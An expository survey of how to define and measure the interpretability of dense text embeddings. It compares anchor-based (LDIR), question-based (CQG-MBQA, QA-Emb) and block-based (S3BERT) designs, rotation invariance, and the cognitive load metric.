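# Defining and Measuring the Interpretability of Dense Text Embeddings

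## Text embeddings and the question of measuring their interpretability

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, such as a sentence, a search query or a whole document. An encoder, usually a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns every text into a list of the same length. It is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Search engines use embeddings to find passages that answer a query even when the wording differs. Other systems use them to sort documents by topic or to select text to give a chatbot before it replies. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and common encoders have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions.

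In most text embeddings, the dimensions have no stated meaning. An encoder may give a sentence the value 0.71 in the first dimension and −0.03 in the second, and even the people who trained it cannot readily say what either number means. This matters little for film recommendations but more in law or medicine, where someone may have to explain why a system treated two documents as similar. Several research groups have therefore built embeddings in which every number has a stated meaning, and they call these embeddings interpretable for that reason. It is harder to determine whether the embeddings really are interpretable, especially when the values are real numbers such as 0.53 rather than just ones and zeros.

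### Comparing two embeddings

The usual score for a pair of embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors' values on each dimension and adds the products. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of u's squared values. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

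*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentences "Most people in the world like Apple" and "Most people in the ..." to show the weakness of methods that work from individual words. If each dimension counts one English word, the first sentence has seven ones and the second has nine, with seven in common. Their cosine is therefore 7 / (√7 × √9), or about 0.88, a high similarity for two sentences that contradict each other. This weakness explains much of the appeal of encoders that process the whole sentence.

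### Scoring quality

Researchers judge embeddings on tasks with known answers, and three scores turn up in nearly every paper on the interpretable kind.

For semantic textual similarity (STS), people rate how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, typically on a scale from 0 to 5. The researcher computes the cosine between each pair's embeddings, ranks the pairs once by rating and once by cosine, and correlates the two sets of ranks. This is the Spearman correlation. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Only the order matters, so an encoder whose cosines all fall between 0.8 and 0.9 can still get a perfect score. Papers usually multiply the correlation by 100 and average it over several datasets.

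The score for retrieval is normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results (nDCG@10). Documents are ranked by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. Each relevant document in the top ten adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(rank + 1) to a total, so a document counts in full at rank 1 and by half at rank 3. This total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering. For clustering, an algorithm groups texts by their embeddings, and the V-measure compares the groups with known categories. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity (whether each group holds texts of a single category) and completeness (whether each category ends up in a single group). Putting every text in its own group would give perfect homogeneity but reduce completeness, and therefore lower the V-measure.

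*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people do on the same tasks by giving human annotators small samples from standard datasets. On four English STS sets, with 30 to 50 pairs in each sample, the annotators reached a Spearman correlation of about 83, compared with 88.5 for the best of 13 encoders. On English clustering, their V-measure averaged 67.4, but ranged from 97.6 on articles about cities to 49.2 on scientific preprints, where two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance. An STS average in the low eighties is therefore roughly human-level, though the samples are too small for any finer comparison.

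All three scores depend on the angles or distances between whole vectors. Rotating every vector in a collection the same way changes the individual values but not the scores. A high score is therefore not evidence that any single dimension has a meaning.

### Four kinds of embedding

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, set four kinds of embedding side by side. The sample vectors here are theirs.

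| Kind | Sample vector | What one value records | Usual number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box dense | 0.71, −0.03, …, 0.13 | Nothing that anyone has stated | 768 to 4,096 |
| Bag-of-words | 12, 5, …, 0 | How often one word occurs in the text | About 30,000 |
| Question-based | 1, 0, …, 1 | The answer to one yes/no question about the text | About 10,000 |
| Anchor-based | 0.16, 0.83, …, 0.35 | The text's similarity to one fixed reference text | 200 to 500 |

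An embedding is dense if its values are real numbers and nearly all of them are nonzero. Bag-of-words is sparse, because its vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and a sentence uses perhaps twenty, so the other values are zero. It is also the oldest of the four and the easiest to check, since anyone can count the words. The version in these comparisons uses the vocabulary of BERT, a widely used language model, and some of its 28,996 entries are fragments of words. The Apple sentences illustrate the weakness of bag-of-words.

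Question-based embeddings still have dimensions that can be checked, but they no longer depend on a text's exact wording. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example text "A study shows that exercise is good for health." The answers to "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?" are yes, no and yes, so the embedding is [1, 0, 1]. This is called a binary embedding because every value is 0 or 1.

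In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed the QA-Emb method for neuroscience research. They wanted a model that neuroscientists could read and that would predict brain activity, recorded by functional MRI, from the podcast stories three people were listening to. They prompted GPT-4 to write yes/no questions that might matter for the task, which yielded 674, and had smaller language models answer each question about each ten-word stretch of story. A selection step then cut the list to 29. For one participant, those 29 questions predicted the recordings slightly better than an established interpretable baseline with 985 features (a mean correlation of 0.122 against 0.118). Benara and colleagues acknowledge that QA-Emb needs one call to a language model per dimension, and that the stated meaning of a dimension holds only as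 far as the model answers the question correctly.

Sun and colleagues designed a system called CQG-MBQA to make the approach work for text in general. CQG stands for contrastive question generation. They encode a large corpus with a black-box encoder and group the texts into clusters. For each cluster, they show a language model some texts from inside it, some from neighbouring clusters and some from farther off, and prompt it for questions whose answer is yes only for the texts inside. In their toy example, whales and dolphins form one cluster, while sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks form others. "Does it live in water?" is also true of sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" is also true of giraffes, but a question about hunting by echolocation gets a yes only for whales and dolphins. The researchers then test each question on fresh samples and score it by the share of yes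 answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. They keep the best questions and discard near-duplicates. The version they evaluated has 9,614 questions.

Sun and colleagues estimated that putting 10,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, about the 8.8 million texts of the search dataset MS MARCO would cost about $245,000. So they collected the language model's answers for only about a thousand texts per question and trained a small classifier for each question on top of a frozen encoder. Each classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. The classifiers agree with the language model 96% of the time and reduce the cost to about $41. A 1 now means that a classifier, working from a black-box embedding, predicts that the language model would have answered yes.

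The design is still in use. Oda and colleagues keep the contrastive questions and the trained answerer but arrange the questions in four levels, from 213 general ones to 13,914 specific ones, so a reader can look at a few broad questions instead of many narrow ones.

### From relative representations to LDIR

Wang and colleagues attribute the thousands of dimensions that question-based embeddings need to how little information a value of 0 or 1 carries. They replace each question with a fixed reference text, called an anchor, and each yes-or-no answer with a degree of similarity to that anchor.

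They took the idea from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, who had another purpose in mind. Train the same network several times from different random starts, and the same data will land on different coordinates each time, yet the angles between data points barely change. Moschella and colleagues proposed to describe each item x by its similarities to a fixed set of anchors a₁ to aₖ:

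r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, aₖ))

If sim is cosine similarity, rotating, reflecting or rescaling the original space leaves r(x) unchanged. Shifting the space does change r(x), so the method relies on networks keeping their spaces roughly centred. One test used 300 random anchors and about 20,000 words that appear in two separately trained sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's vectors in the two sets was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 after conversion. Random anchors were good enough for the method's aim, which was to compare networks and join parts of networks that had never trained together, and did not involve human readers.

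Wang and colleagues brought them in. Their embedding, LDIR (for low-dimensional dense and interpretable text embeddings with relative representations), starts from a corpus of about 6.8 million texts, the same source that Sun and colleagues used. They remove the long texts and encode the rest with AnglE, a black-box encoder with 1,024 dimensions. Farthest point sampling then picks the anchors. In its usual form the procedure starts from one text and keeps adding whichever text lies farthest from its nearest anchor so far, until it has 200 or 500 of them. The value of a new text t on dimension j is simply

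sⱼ = cos(Enc(aⱼ), Enc(t))

where Enc is the encoder. No further training is necessary, and no calls to a language model.

Anchors are spread out because similar anchors would give similar values, and the dimensions would largely repeat one another. Farthest point sampling generally beat random choice when there were few anchors, but random choice caught up at 800. Using cluster centres did worse than either. Anchors of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) worked better than longer ones. Wang and colleagues made all these choices based on task performance. The procedure does not favour anchors that people would find easy to read, and choosing the most remote texts in a web-scale corpus might well turn up some odd ones.

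The quality results are good. The table gives the averages Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 across seven STS, six retrieval and seven clustering datasets.

| Embedding | Dimensions | STS (Spearman) | Retrieval (nDCG@10) | Clustering (V-measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE, black-box | 1,024 | 85.93 | 56.19 | 42.11 |
| LDIR-500, built on AnglE | 500 | 82.82 | 46.68 | 38.67 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.60 | 29.97 | 35.48 |
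| Bag-of-words | 28,996 | 56.22 | 23.95 | 10.61 |

LDIR scores about three points lower on STS than its underlying encoder, but five points higher than CQG-MBQA with roughly a twentieth as many dimensions. In retrieval, it scores nearly ten points below the encoder. Its performance also depends heavily on which encoder is used. Replacing AnglE with Sentence-BERT, an older model, lowers the STS average of LDIR-500 to 78.55. Results in medicine are more mixed. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QIME*, found LDIR-500 far ahead of CQG-MBQA on biomedical similarity and retrieval, but about a point behind it on clustering.

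### Two titles and four anchors

As an example, Wang and colleagues give the values of two scientific titles on four dimensions. Title A is "Morphological Embeddings for Named Entity Recognition in Morphologically Rich Languages". Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and the like in a text. Title B is "Design Approach to a Novel Dual-Mode Wideband Circular Sector Patch Antenna". The anchors, given here by subject, are also titles or one-line summaries of papers.

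| Dimension | Subject of the anchor | Title A (entity recognition) | Title B (patch antenna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognising named entities and the relations between them | 0.7554 | 0.3941 |
| 2 | Predicting a learner's emotions from dialogue with a tutoring program | 0.5312 | 0.3373 |
| 3 | A tapered slot antenna for fast wireless links | 0.3801 | 0.6874 |
| 4 | A monopulse antenna built from tapered slots | 0.3607 | 0.6561 |

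The broad pattern is easy to follow, since the entity title has its highest value on the entity anchor and the antenna title has its two highest on the antenna anchors. The middling values are harder to interpret. Title A scores 0.53 against a paper on students' emotions, perhaps because both concern language processing, or perhaps for some reason internal to AnglE. It also scores 0.38 against a slot antenna, with which it has almost nothing in common. A question-based embedding would have a 0 there, but here no value is zero and no threshold separates related from unrelated. On these four dimensions alone, the cosine between the two titles is about 0.85, which is high for papers from unrelated fields.

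These anchors are also tidier than some others. Tang and colleagues ran LDIR-500 on a sentence about a patient with a history of lung cancer who came in with chest pain. The top anchor, at 0.532, was a personal story that begins with chest pains and ends with a positive pregnancy test. The second was a passage on thickening of the membranes around the lungs, and the third, at 0.497, was a horoscope for people born under Cancer. Tang and colleagues were presenting a rival, question-based method, so they had reason to pick an example that made LDIR-500 look bad. But their results for CQG-MBQA, which uses questions, also include a poor match. One of its top dimensions for the same patient is whether the article is free of extreme diets and quick fixes, a question that is clear but almost useless. Evidently, a dimension can be easy to read and still be uninformative. The anchor on lung membranes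 suggests that some informative dimensions also take longer to read.

Three groups of researchers give opinions on how interpretable anchors are, but none backs its view with a measurement made on dense values. Wang and colleagues rate LDIR "medium" and both question-based embeddings and bag-of-words "high", because overall relatedness to a text is less explicit than an answer to a question. Tang and colleagues think that long and heterogeneous anchors put a heavy burden on the reader. Oda and colleagues suspect that different people will read the same dense vector differently. Wang and colleagues tried the best-known measure, cognitive load, which counts the dimensions on which two binary embeddings both have a 1, but they concede that it does not apply to vectors like theirs. They write that how to define interpretability for text embeddings, and how to design metrics that suit dense ones,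 "still remains a valuable and open question".

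## Deciding what has to be interpretable

Anyone who evaluates an embedding's interpretability has to define the term first, because a measure that suits one definition may be useless for another. Lipton (2016) made this point about machine learning in general in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and Lipton compared their motives and methods and found that they meant several different things.

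Lipton distinguishes several senses of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation. A model that remains opaque can still be given post-hoc explanations, such as a sentence of text or a list of similar cases. Lipton asks anyone who claims interpretability to choose one definition and show that the model meets it.

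Bag-of-words is simulatable, since anyone can count words. LDIR is partly decomposable. A value of 0.53 is easy to describe as the similarity to one named text, but nobody could calculate it by hand, because it comes from the encoder AnglE. CQG-MBQA has the same limitation, since its yes/no answers come from classifiers that work on a black-box embedding. Both systems put a readable layer on top of an unreadable one, so at most the top layer is interpretable.

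### Four things to interpret

With embeddings, researchers also have to choose whether a claim of interpretability concerns a single dimension, a block of dimensions, the similarity score of two texts, or the whole vector.

A single dimension is interpretable if it has a description that lets a reader tell why some texts have high values on it and others have low ones. Wang and colleagues defend this definition for anchors, as do the groups that build question-based embeddings. The interpretable unit need not be one of the encoder's own dimensions. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes how to rewrite the vector of each word or word piece as a combination of learned features and then follow those features into the sentence vector. *iBERT* (2025) presents an encoder that builds sentence embeddings from "sense vectors", so a reader can examine which senses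 went into each embedding.

Calling a block of dimensions interpretable means claiming that comparing two texts on that block alone shows how similar they are in one named respect, such as negation. The individual numbers in the block need not mean anything. Opitz and Frank (2022) defend this view in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* with a system called S3BERT.

A claim about the similarity score concerns a pair of texts, and it is true if the explanation accounts for the score that pair received. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field with a focus on similarity scores. It starts from questions that a search engine's users might have, such as why certain documents came back and another is missing, or whether a high score reflects shared meaning, a looser relatedness, or just shared words.

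The whole vector is interpretable if someone who has only the vector can recover what it encodes. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) describes an attempt at this for scientific texts. The system produces a separate embedding for each aspect of a text, and a decoder turns each embedding back into words. In the decoder, a small network converts the embedding into five token-like inputs for a language model whose weights stay fixed. The network is trained to bring the model's output close to the summary sentence that the embedding came from. A language model can write a plausible sentence even when the embedding contains little information. Lipton warns about post-hoc explanations for this reason, and a fair test would have to compare the decoded sentence with the original text.

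Making one of these objects interpretable does not guarantee that the others are. A reader could understand all 500 anchors of LDIR and still not see why two texts have a cosine of 0.85, since that score combines 500 products. A decoder may describe a black-box vector well without giving a meaning to any dimension. Which object has to be interpretable depends on the use. The neuroscientists whom Benara and colleagues had in mind need readable dimensions, while a lawyer who has to say why a system matched two contracts needs an explanation of that pair's score.

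### Why black-box dimensions have no special standing

The case against interpreting single dimensions of a black-box embedding is geometric. Suppose two texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes their coordinates, but their cosine is still 0.6.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Product on dimension 1 | Product on dimension 2 | Cosine |
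|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After the turn | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.14, 0.99) | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The rotation changes every coordinate but not the cosine. This holds in any number of dimensions because a rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. The inner product of the rotated vectors is therefore (Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv, and lengths are unchanged for the same reason.

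The products matter as much as the coordinates because people use them to explain the score. Before the turn, dimension 1 accounts for the whole score of 0.6. After the turn, dimension 1 lowers the score slightly and dimension 2 contributes slightly more than 0.6. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, and the score gives no reason to prefer either. Explaining a score by its dimensions therefore requires an independent reason to choose one set of axes.

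If two training runs yield nearly the same cosines, their vectors generally differ by something close to a rotation, so a meaning found in dimension 12 of one model may not be in dimension 12 of the next. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained two word-embedding models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings and listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each dimension. The two models' lists overlapped much more after Zobnin rotated each model onto axes computed from its own word vectors, at least for the leading axes. Several of those axes also had a recognisable theme, such as surnames, foreign words or fairy-tale characters. A rotation can thus make some dimensions easier to read without reducing the quality of the embeddings.

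It may only move the readability around, however. Zobnin scores dimension k by adding up, over all pairs of words i and j, the product of their values on k times the inner product of their vectors:

interpₖ = Σᵢⱼ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The score is high when similar words have similar values on the dimension. Zobnin proved that the sum of the scores over all dimensions is the same under every rotation. If the two vectors in the table stood for two words, the dimensions would score 2.08 and 0.64 before the rotation and 0.40 and 2.32 after it, totaling 2.72 both times. The average score therefore cannot show that one set of axes is more readable than another. Anyone who proposes a measure for single dimensions should check that its average changes under rotation.

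*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) concludes from the geometry that readers should interpret predictive performance and structural relationships, but not the coordinate values. Recent measurements suggest that this goes slightly too far, at least for language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through 12 models. For each unit of one model, they found the unit of another model whose values correlated with it most strongly, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models.

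de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched units to recordings of brain activity and to linguistic features such as grammatical correctness or emotional tone. If the axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would have made no difference. But the models' own axes also fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find, so they call the axes "partially canonical". They distinguish two claims that people often run together. An axis may recur across separately trained systems, or it may line up with a feature that people can name, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Their data also come from the internal layers of language models. Text encoders trained on cosines may have even less reason to favour particular axes, although nobody in this debate seems to have checked.

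### What anchors gain from this

Rotating the embedding space does not change anchor-based values, because the anchor and text vectors rotate together. If the anchor is (1, 0) and the text is (0.6, 0.8), the value is 0.6 before and after the rotation.

In *Are Economists Open to AI?*, Wang and Ge (2026) measure opinions in 1.25 million posts from an anonymous economics forum. They average the embeddings of published papers on each topic, then take the inner product of each post's embedding with that average. This relies on inner products staying the same when all embeddings are rotated together. If H is the rotation, then (HV)ᵀ(Hr) = Vᵀr, where the columns of V are the topic averages and r is the post's embedding. They say the raw coordinates have no comparable topic meaning.

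This supports interpreting each dimension on its own. The value 0.6 describes the angle between two texts in a given encoder and does not depend on the choice of coordinate system. But it is guaranteed to stay the same only under changes that preserve angles. Wang and Ge suggest that switching to a new embedding model would leave their values unchanged as long as relative similarities stay constant, and they expect modern models to meet this condition often. A word-vector test by Moschella and colleagues is less encouraging. Even after conversion to anchor similarities, a word's ten nearest neighbours in FastText and Word2Vec overlapped only partly, with a Jaccard score (shared items divided by all items in either list) of 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. Changing the encoder can therefore change what an anchor dimension picks out, even though its description stays the same.

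Stability under rotation does not make a value easier to understand, because a value measured against a random string of characters would be just as stable. A high value also leaves out much about the text. Wang and Ge point out that a post close to the topic of AI may welcome the technology or resist it.

The benchmarks compare LDIR's lists of 500 values by their cosines, so rotating all the lists in the same way would leave the similarity and retrieval scores unchanged. However, each new value would mix similarities to many anchors instead of giving the similarity to one. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure whether the individual values are interpretable.

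### Three ways to explain a score

When the similarity score is what has to be interpretable, the explanation need not come from single dimensions. Opitz and colleagues sort the available explanation methods into three families.

Methods in the first family shape the embedding space itself so that its parts have meanings. They include question-based embeddings, systems with a block of dimensions for each aspect, and designs that represent a text as a high-dimensional box, where one box inside another can represent one statement that follows from another. LDIR would also fit here. These methods can produce a readable description of a text without comparing it with another, but someone has to choose the questions, aspects or anchors.

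Set-based methods keep many vectors per text, usually one for each token. In the search model ColBERT, each token of the query looks for its best match among the tokens of the passage, and the score is the sum of these best matches:

sim(x, y) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

where qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and pⱼ that of the j-th passage token. A reader can see which pairs of words produced the total. Yet by the last layer of the network each token's vector has absorbed information from the words around it. As Opitz and colleagues caution, a match between the vectors for "bank" and "river" may owe much to neighbouring words, so the alignment can mislead.

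The third family, attribution, leaves the encoder as it is and divides the score among pairs of input words, at some computational cost.

Opitz and colleagues doubt that there is a single right explanation for a score, because no method in any family is guaranteed to be faithful. They recommend treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. For example, several lines of work all suggest that encoders are not sensitive enough to negation. This advice is sensible for someone studying an encoder, but it is less helpful for choosing between two embeddings that are both claimed to be interpretable, because that choice requires a common standard.

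### Blocks of dimensions in S3BERT

Opitz and Frank address negation directly. They start from a 384-dimensional Sentence-BERT encoder and reserve a block of 16 dimensions for each of 15 aspects of meaning. The remaining 144 form a residual block for whatever those aspects miss.

To teach the blocks their roles, they convert sentences into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a kind of graph that spells out who did what to whom, what is negated and which words refer to the same thing. For a pair of sentences, an AMR metric gives the similarity of the two graphs in one aspect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce

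(1/K) Σₖ [Mₖ − βₖ cos(uₖ, vₖ)]²

where K is the number of aspects, Mₖ is the metric for aspect k, uₖ and vₖ are the two sentences' values on the k-th block, and βₖ is a learned scaling factor. A second objective keeps the overall cosines close to those of the original encoder. Without it, the Spearman correlation with human ratings on a standard STS dataset fell to 51.7. With it, S3BERT reached 83.7, slightly above the original encoder's 83.1.

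The table shows how well cosines from different parts of the embedding tracked the AMR metrics on 2,500 test pairs (Spearman correlation times 100).

| Aspect | Original encoder, all 384 dimensions | Original encoder, 16 random dimensions | S3BERT block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 76.7 | 64.5 | 74.0 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 40.8 | 60.8 |
| Quantifiers | 11.5 | 10.0 | 74.6 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | −1.1 | 51.1 |
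| Negation | −2.0 | 0.0 | 33.0 |

Sixteen random dimensions of the original encoder did almost as well on concepts as all 384, as one would expect if the information is spread across the axes. Opitz and Frank also used an optimisation program to pick the best existing dimensions for each aspect, but it scored only 3.4 on negation and 11.8 on quantifiers. The encoder's own dimensions did not already capture these aspects, and the blocks acquired them through training. Even after training, the correlation for negation was only 33, so the label "negation" somewhat overstates what the block captures.

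S3BERT's blocks are interpretable only through their similarity values, as Opitz and colleagues acknowledge. The 16 numbers in a sentence's negation block do not show whether the sentence contains a negation. A reader has to compare them with the negation block of a second sentence to learn how well the two match on negation. Training constrained only the cosine between two such blocks, and rotating a block in the same way for every sentence would leave these cosines unchanged, so the rotation argument also applies within each block.

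The values can be informative when two sentences are compared. For "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese", the overall similarity is moderately high, but the similarity in the negation block is −0.30. "The cat scratches a cat" and "The cat scratches itself" score about 0.8 overall but only 0.41 on coreference (which words refer to the same thing).

How far these values explain the overall score is another matter. The cosine of two vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines of their blocks:

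cos(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ cos(uₖ, vₖ), with wₖ = ‖uₖ‖‖vₖ‖ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

The sum includes the residual block, which has no stated meaning. A low value on one aspect may barely affect the total if the parts of the vectors in that block are short. Opitz and Frank give the example of two cats looking at a window and a white cat looking out of one. People rated the pair 0.52, and the quantifier block came out at −0.15, but S3BERT's overall score stayed at 0.70 or above. The quantifier value may explain the human rating, but it doesn't explain the model's score. On the STS data, similarities from the residual block alone ranked the pairs almost exactly as the full embedding did, with a correlation of 99.3. The best of the blocks for specific aspects, concepts, reached 88.3.

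### Stated meaning and understanding

A stated meaning can also be accurate but hard to understand. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines a system as interpretable if it can be explained to people in terms they understand. The dimensions of LDIR have a stated meaning by construction, so no experiment could refute it. But if an anchor were in a language the reader did not know, the dimension's meaning would be just as exact and the reader would not understand it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people understand the values.

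Question-based embeddings can fail in the opposite way, when the question is clear but the value doesn't match the answer a person would give. Oda and colleagues got the best performance in their experiments when the threshold for counting an answer as "yes" was a predicted probability of only about 0.3. They warn that too low a threshold may produce a yes where a reader would answer no. Choosing the threshold that scores best on a benchmark can therefore make the values less accurate as answers to the questions.

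Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of testing for such claims. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. For example, they might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say which changes to the input would change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy, such as the number of items in an explanation, instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, and they ask that the level of testing match the claim.

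By that standard, the case for anchors is incomplete, because cognitive load is a proxy and Wang and colleagues have yet to do a human evaluation. Oda and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for their questions. The two designs would also be hard to compare by counting anchors and questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and point out that a prototype (a typical example) can contain far more information than a single feature. They ask whether people can handle similar numbers of each. An anchor is much like a prototype, so 14 anchors may well take longer to read than 14 questions.

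What has to be interpretable also depends on the reader and the time available. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experts to bring their own cognitive chunks to the task. A chest physician would presumably understand LDIR's anchor on thickened lung membranes quickly, while a hospital administrator might get nothing from it.

"Understandable" therefore covers several properties, each of which needs its own test.

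| Property | What has to be true | How an embedding can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable meaning | Texts with high values on a dimension share something that a reader can spot | The top texts for an anchor have no visible theme |
| Predictive description | The description lets someone foresee the values of new texts | A paper on entity recognition gets 0.53 on an anchor about students' emotions |
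| Faithfulness | The explanation reflects what actually produced the embedding or the score | A decoder fills gaps in the vector with plausible text |
| Manageable size | A person can inspect everything the explanation contains | Two texts share hundreds of "yes" answers |
| Agreement among readers | Different people draw the same conclusion from the same values | One reader takes 0.4 for a strong link and another for noise |

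Recognisable meaning and predictive description apply mostly to single dimensions, while manageable size usually applies to the explanation of a score. Faithfulness and agreement matter for all four objects. Improving one property can weaken another. For instance, showing only the three highest anchors would shorten an explanation but could leave out most of what produced the score.

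## Cognitive load and why it fails on real-valued vectors

Cognitive load concerns only one property of an interpretable embedding, manageable size. Sun and colleagues introduced it alongside CQG-MBQA, adapting the idea from COGAM, an earlier method that counts the visual chunks in an explanation. They reasoned that someone who wants to know why two texts are similar has to consider every question that gets a yes for both. For two binary embeddings u and v with m dimensions, they define the load as the inner product:

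cognitive load = ⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

Each product is 1 if both values are 1, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of shared yes answers. A lower load is supposed to mean a more interpretable embedding.

Sun and colleagues illustrate their embedding with the titles of two medical studies. Title A is about a trial of cocoa flavanols that measured cognitive function and blood pressure in elderly people. Title B is about dark chocolate and blood pressure in people with hypertension. The table gives the answers to nine of the 9,614 questions, slightly shortened.

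| Question | Title A | Title B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it intended for educational purposes? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it based on data from human participants? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it related to personal health or well-being? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it focus on the effects of a specific disease? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it aim to understand or treat neurological conditions? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does its method meet scientific standards? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
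| Does it discuss the role of food in human health? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it related to medical or health professions? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it emphasise the importance of variables? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The load on these nine questions is 5. Each title has seven yes answers, so the cosine is 5 / (√7 × √7), or about 0.71.

### Published values

The loads are far higher when all the questions are used. Sun and colleagues averaged the loads over the sentence pairs of seven STS datasets. Their comparison includes QAEmb-MBQA, their own adaptation of QA-Emb to general text. In QAEmb-MBQA, a language model writes questions from example texts and trained classifiers answer them.

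| Embedding | Dimensions | Average load | Range across datasets | Load as a share of dimensions | STS (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 28,996 | 6 | 4 to 8 | 0.02% | 56.22 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 449 | 413 to 481 | 4.7% | 77.60 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | 10,654 | 1,467 | 1,018 to 1,626 | 13.8% | 65.20 |

CQG-MBQA has a lower cognitive load and higher quality than QAEmb-MBQA. Sun and colleagues attribute this to their contrastive questions, since prompting a model with example texts alone tends to produce generic questions whose answer is yes for a great many texts. The comparison does not evaluate the original QA-Emb, whose load could not exceed 29 with the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues selected for predicting brain activity.

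Even the better of the two question-based scores is hard to call manageable. The nine questions in the chocolate example average ten words each when written in full. At that length, 449 questions come to about 4,500 words to explain the similarity of two sentences. Nobody would read them all, so the load is better understood as a way of ranking embeddings than as an estimate of what a user does.

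### Trading load against quality

Two settings control the load of a question-based embedding. One is the threshold τ. A question gets a 1 if the classifier's predicted probability of a yes exceeds τ, and a 0 otherwise. Suppose three questions get probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 for one text and 0.80, 0.55 and 0.70 for another. The load is 3 at a threshold of 0.3, 2 at 0.5, 1 at 0.7 and 0 at 0.9. Raising the threshold can only turn ones into zeros, so it never increases the load.

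The zeros eventually reduce quality by erasing distinctions between texts. Sun and colleagues present this as a choice for the user, who might set a high threshold to decide quickly, accepting a cruder embedding, or a low one for careful analysis.

The threshold also affects whether the yes answers are right. At the default of 0.5, the classifiers of CQG-MBQA reproduced 97% of the language model's yes answers on held-out texts, but only 74% of the yes answers they gave matched the language model's. Their overall accuracy was still 96% because most answers are no. If errors on two texts were independent, both answers would be right for only about 55% of the shared yes answers (0.74 × 0.74). The real figure is probably higher for similar texts, because a classifier is likely to make the same decision on both. Still, the language model would have answered no to some of the 449 questions, and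 these are included in the load.

The other setting is the number of questions. As Sun and colleagues add questions to CQG-MBQA, its STS score rises up to about 3,000 questions and then levels off, but the load keeps growing. Wang and colleagues estimated from the published curves that a version with 1,000 questions would have a load of 43 and an STS score of 75.24. Cutting the questions by nine tenths would therefore reduce the load by about the same proportion and lower the STS score by a little over two points.

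The load seems to grow because there are more questions to count. Sun and colleagues attribute the growth to a higher proportion of yes answers, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the proportion of shared yes answers barely rises, from 4.3% of the dimensions with 1,000 questions to 4.7% with 9,614. Comparing the loads of two embeddings is therefore partly a comparison of their lengths.

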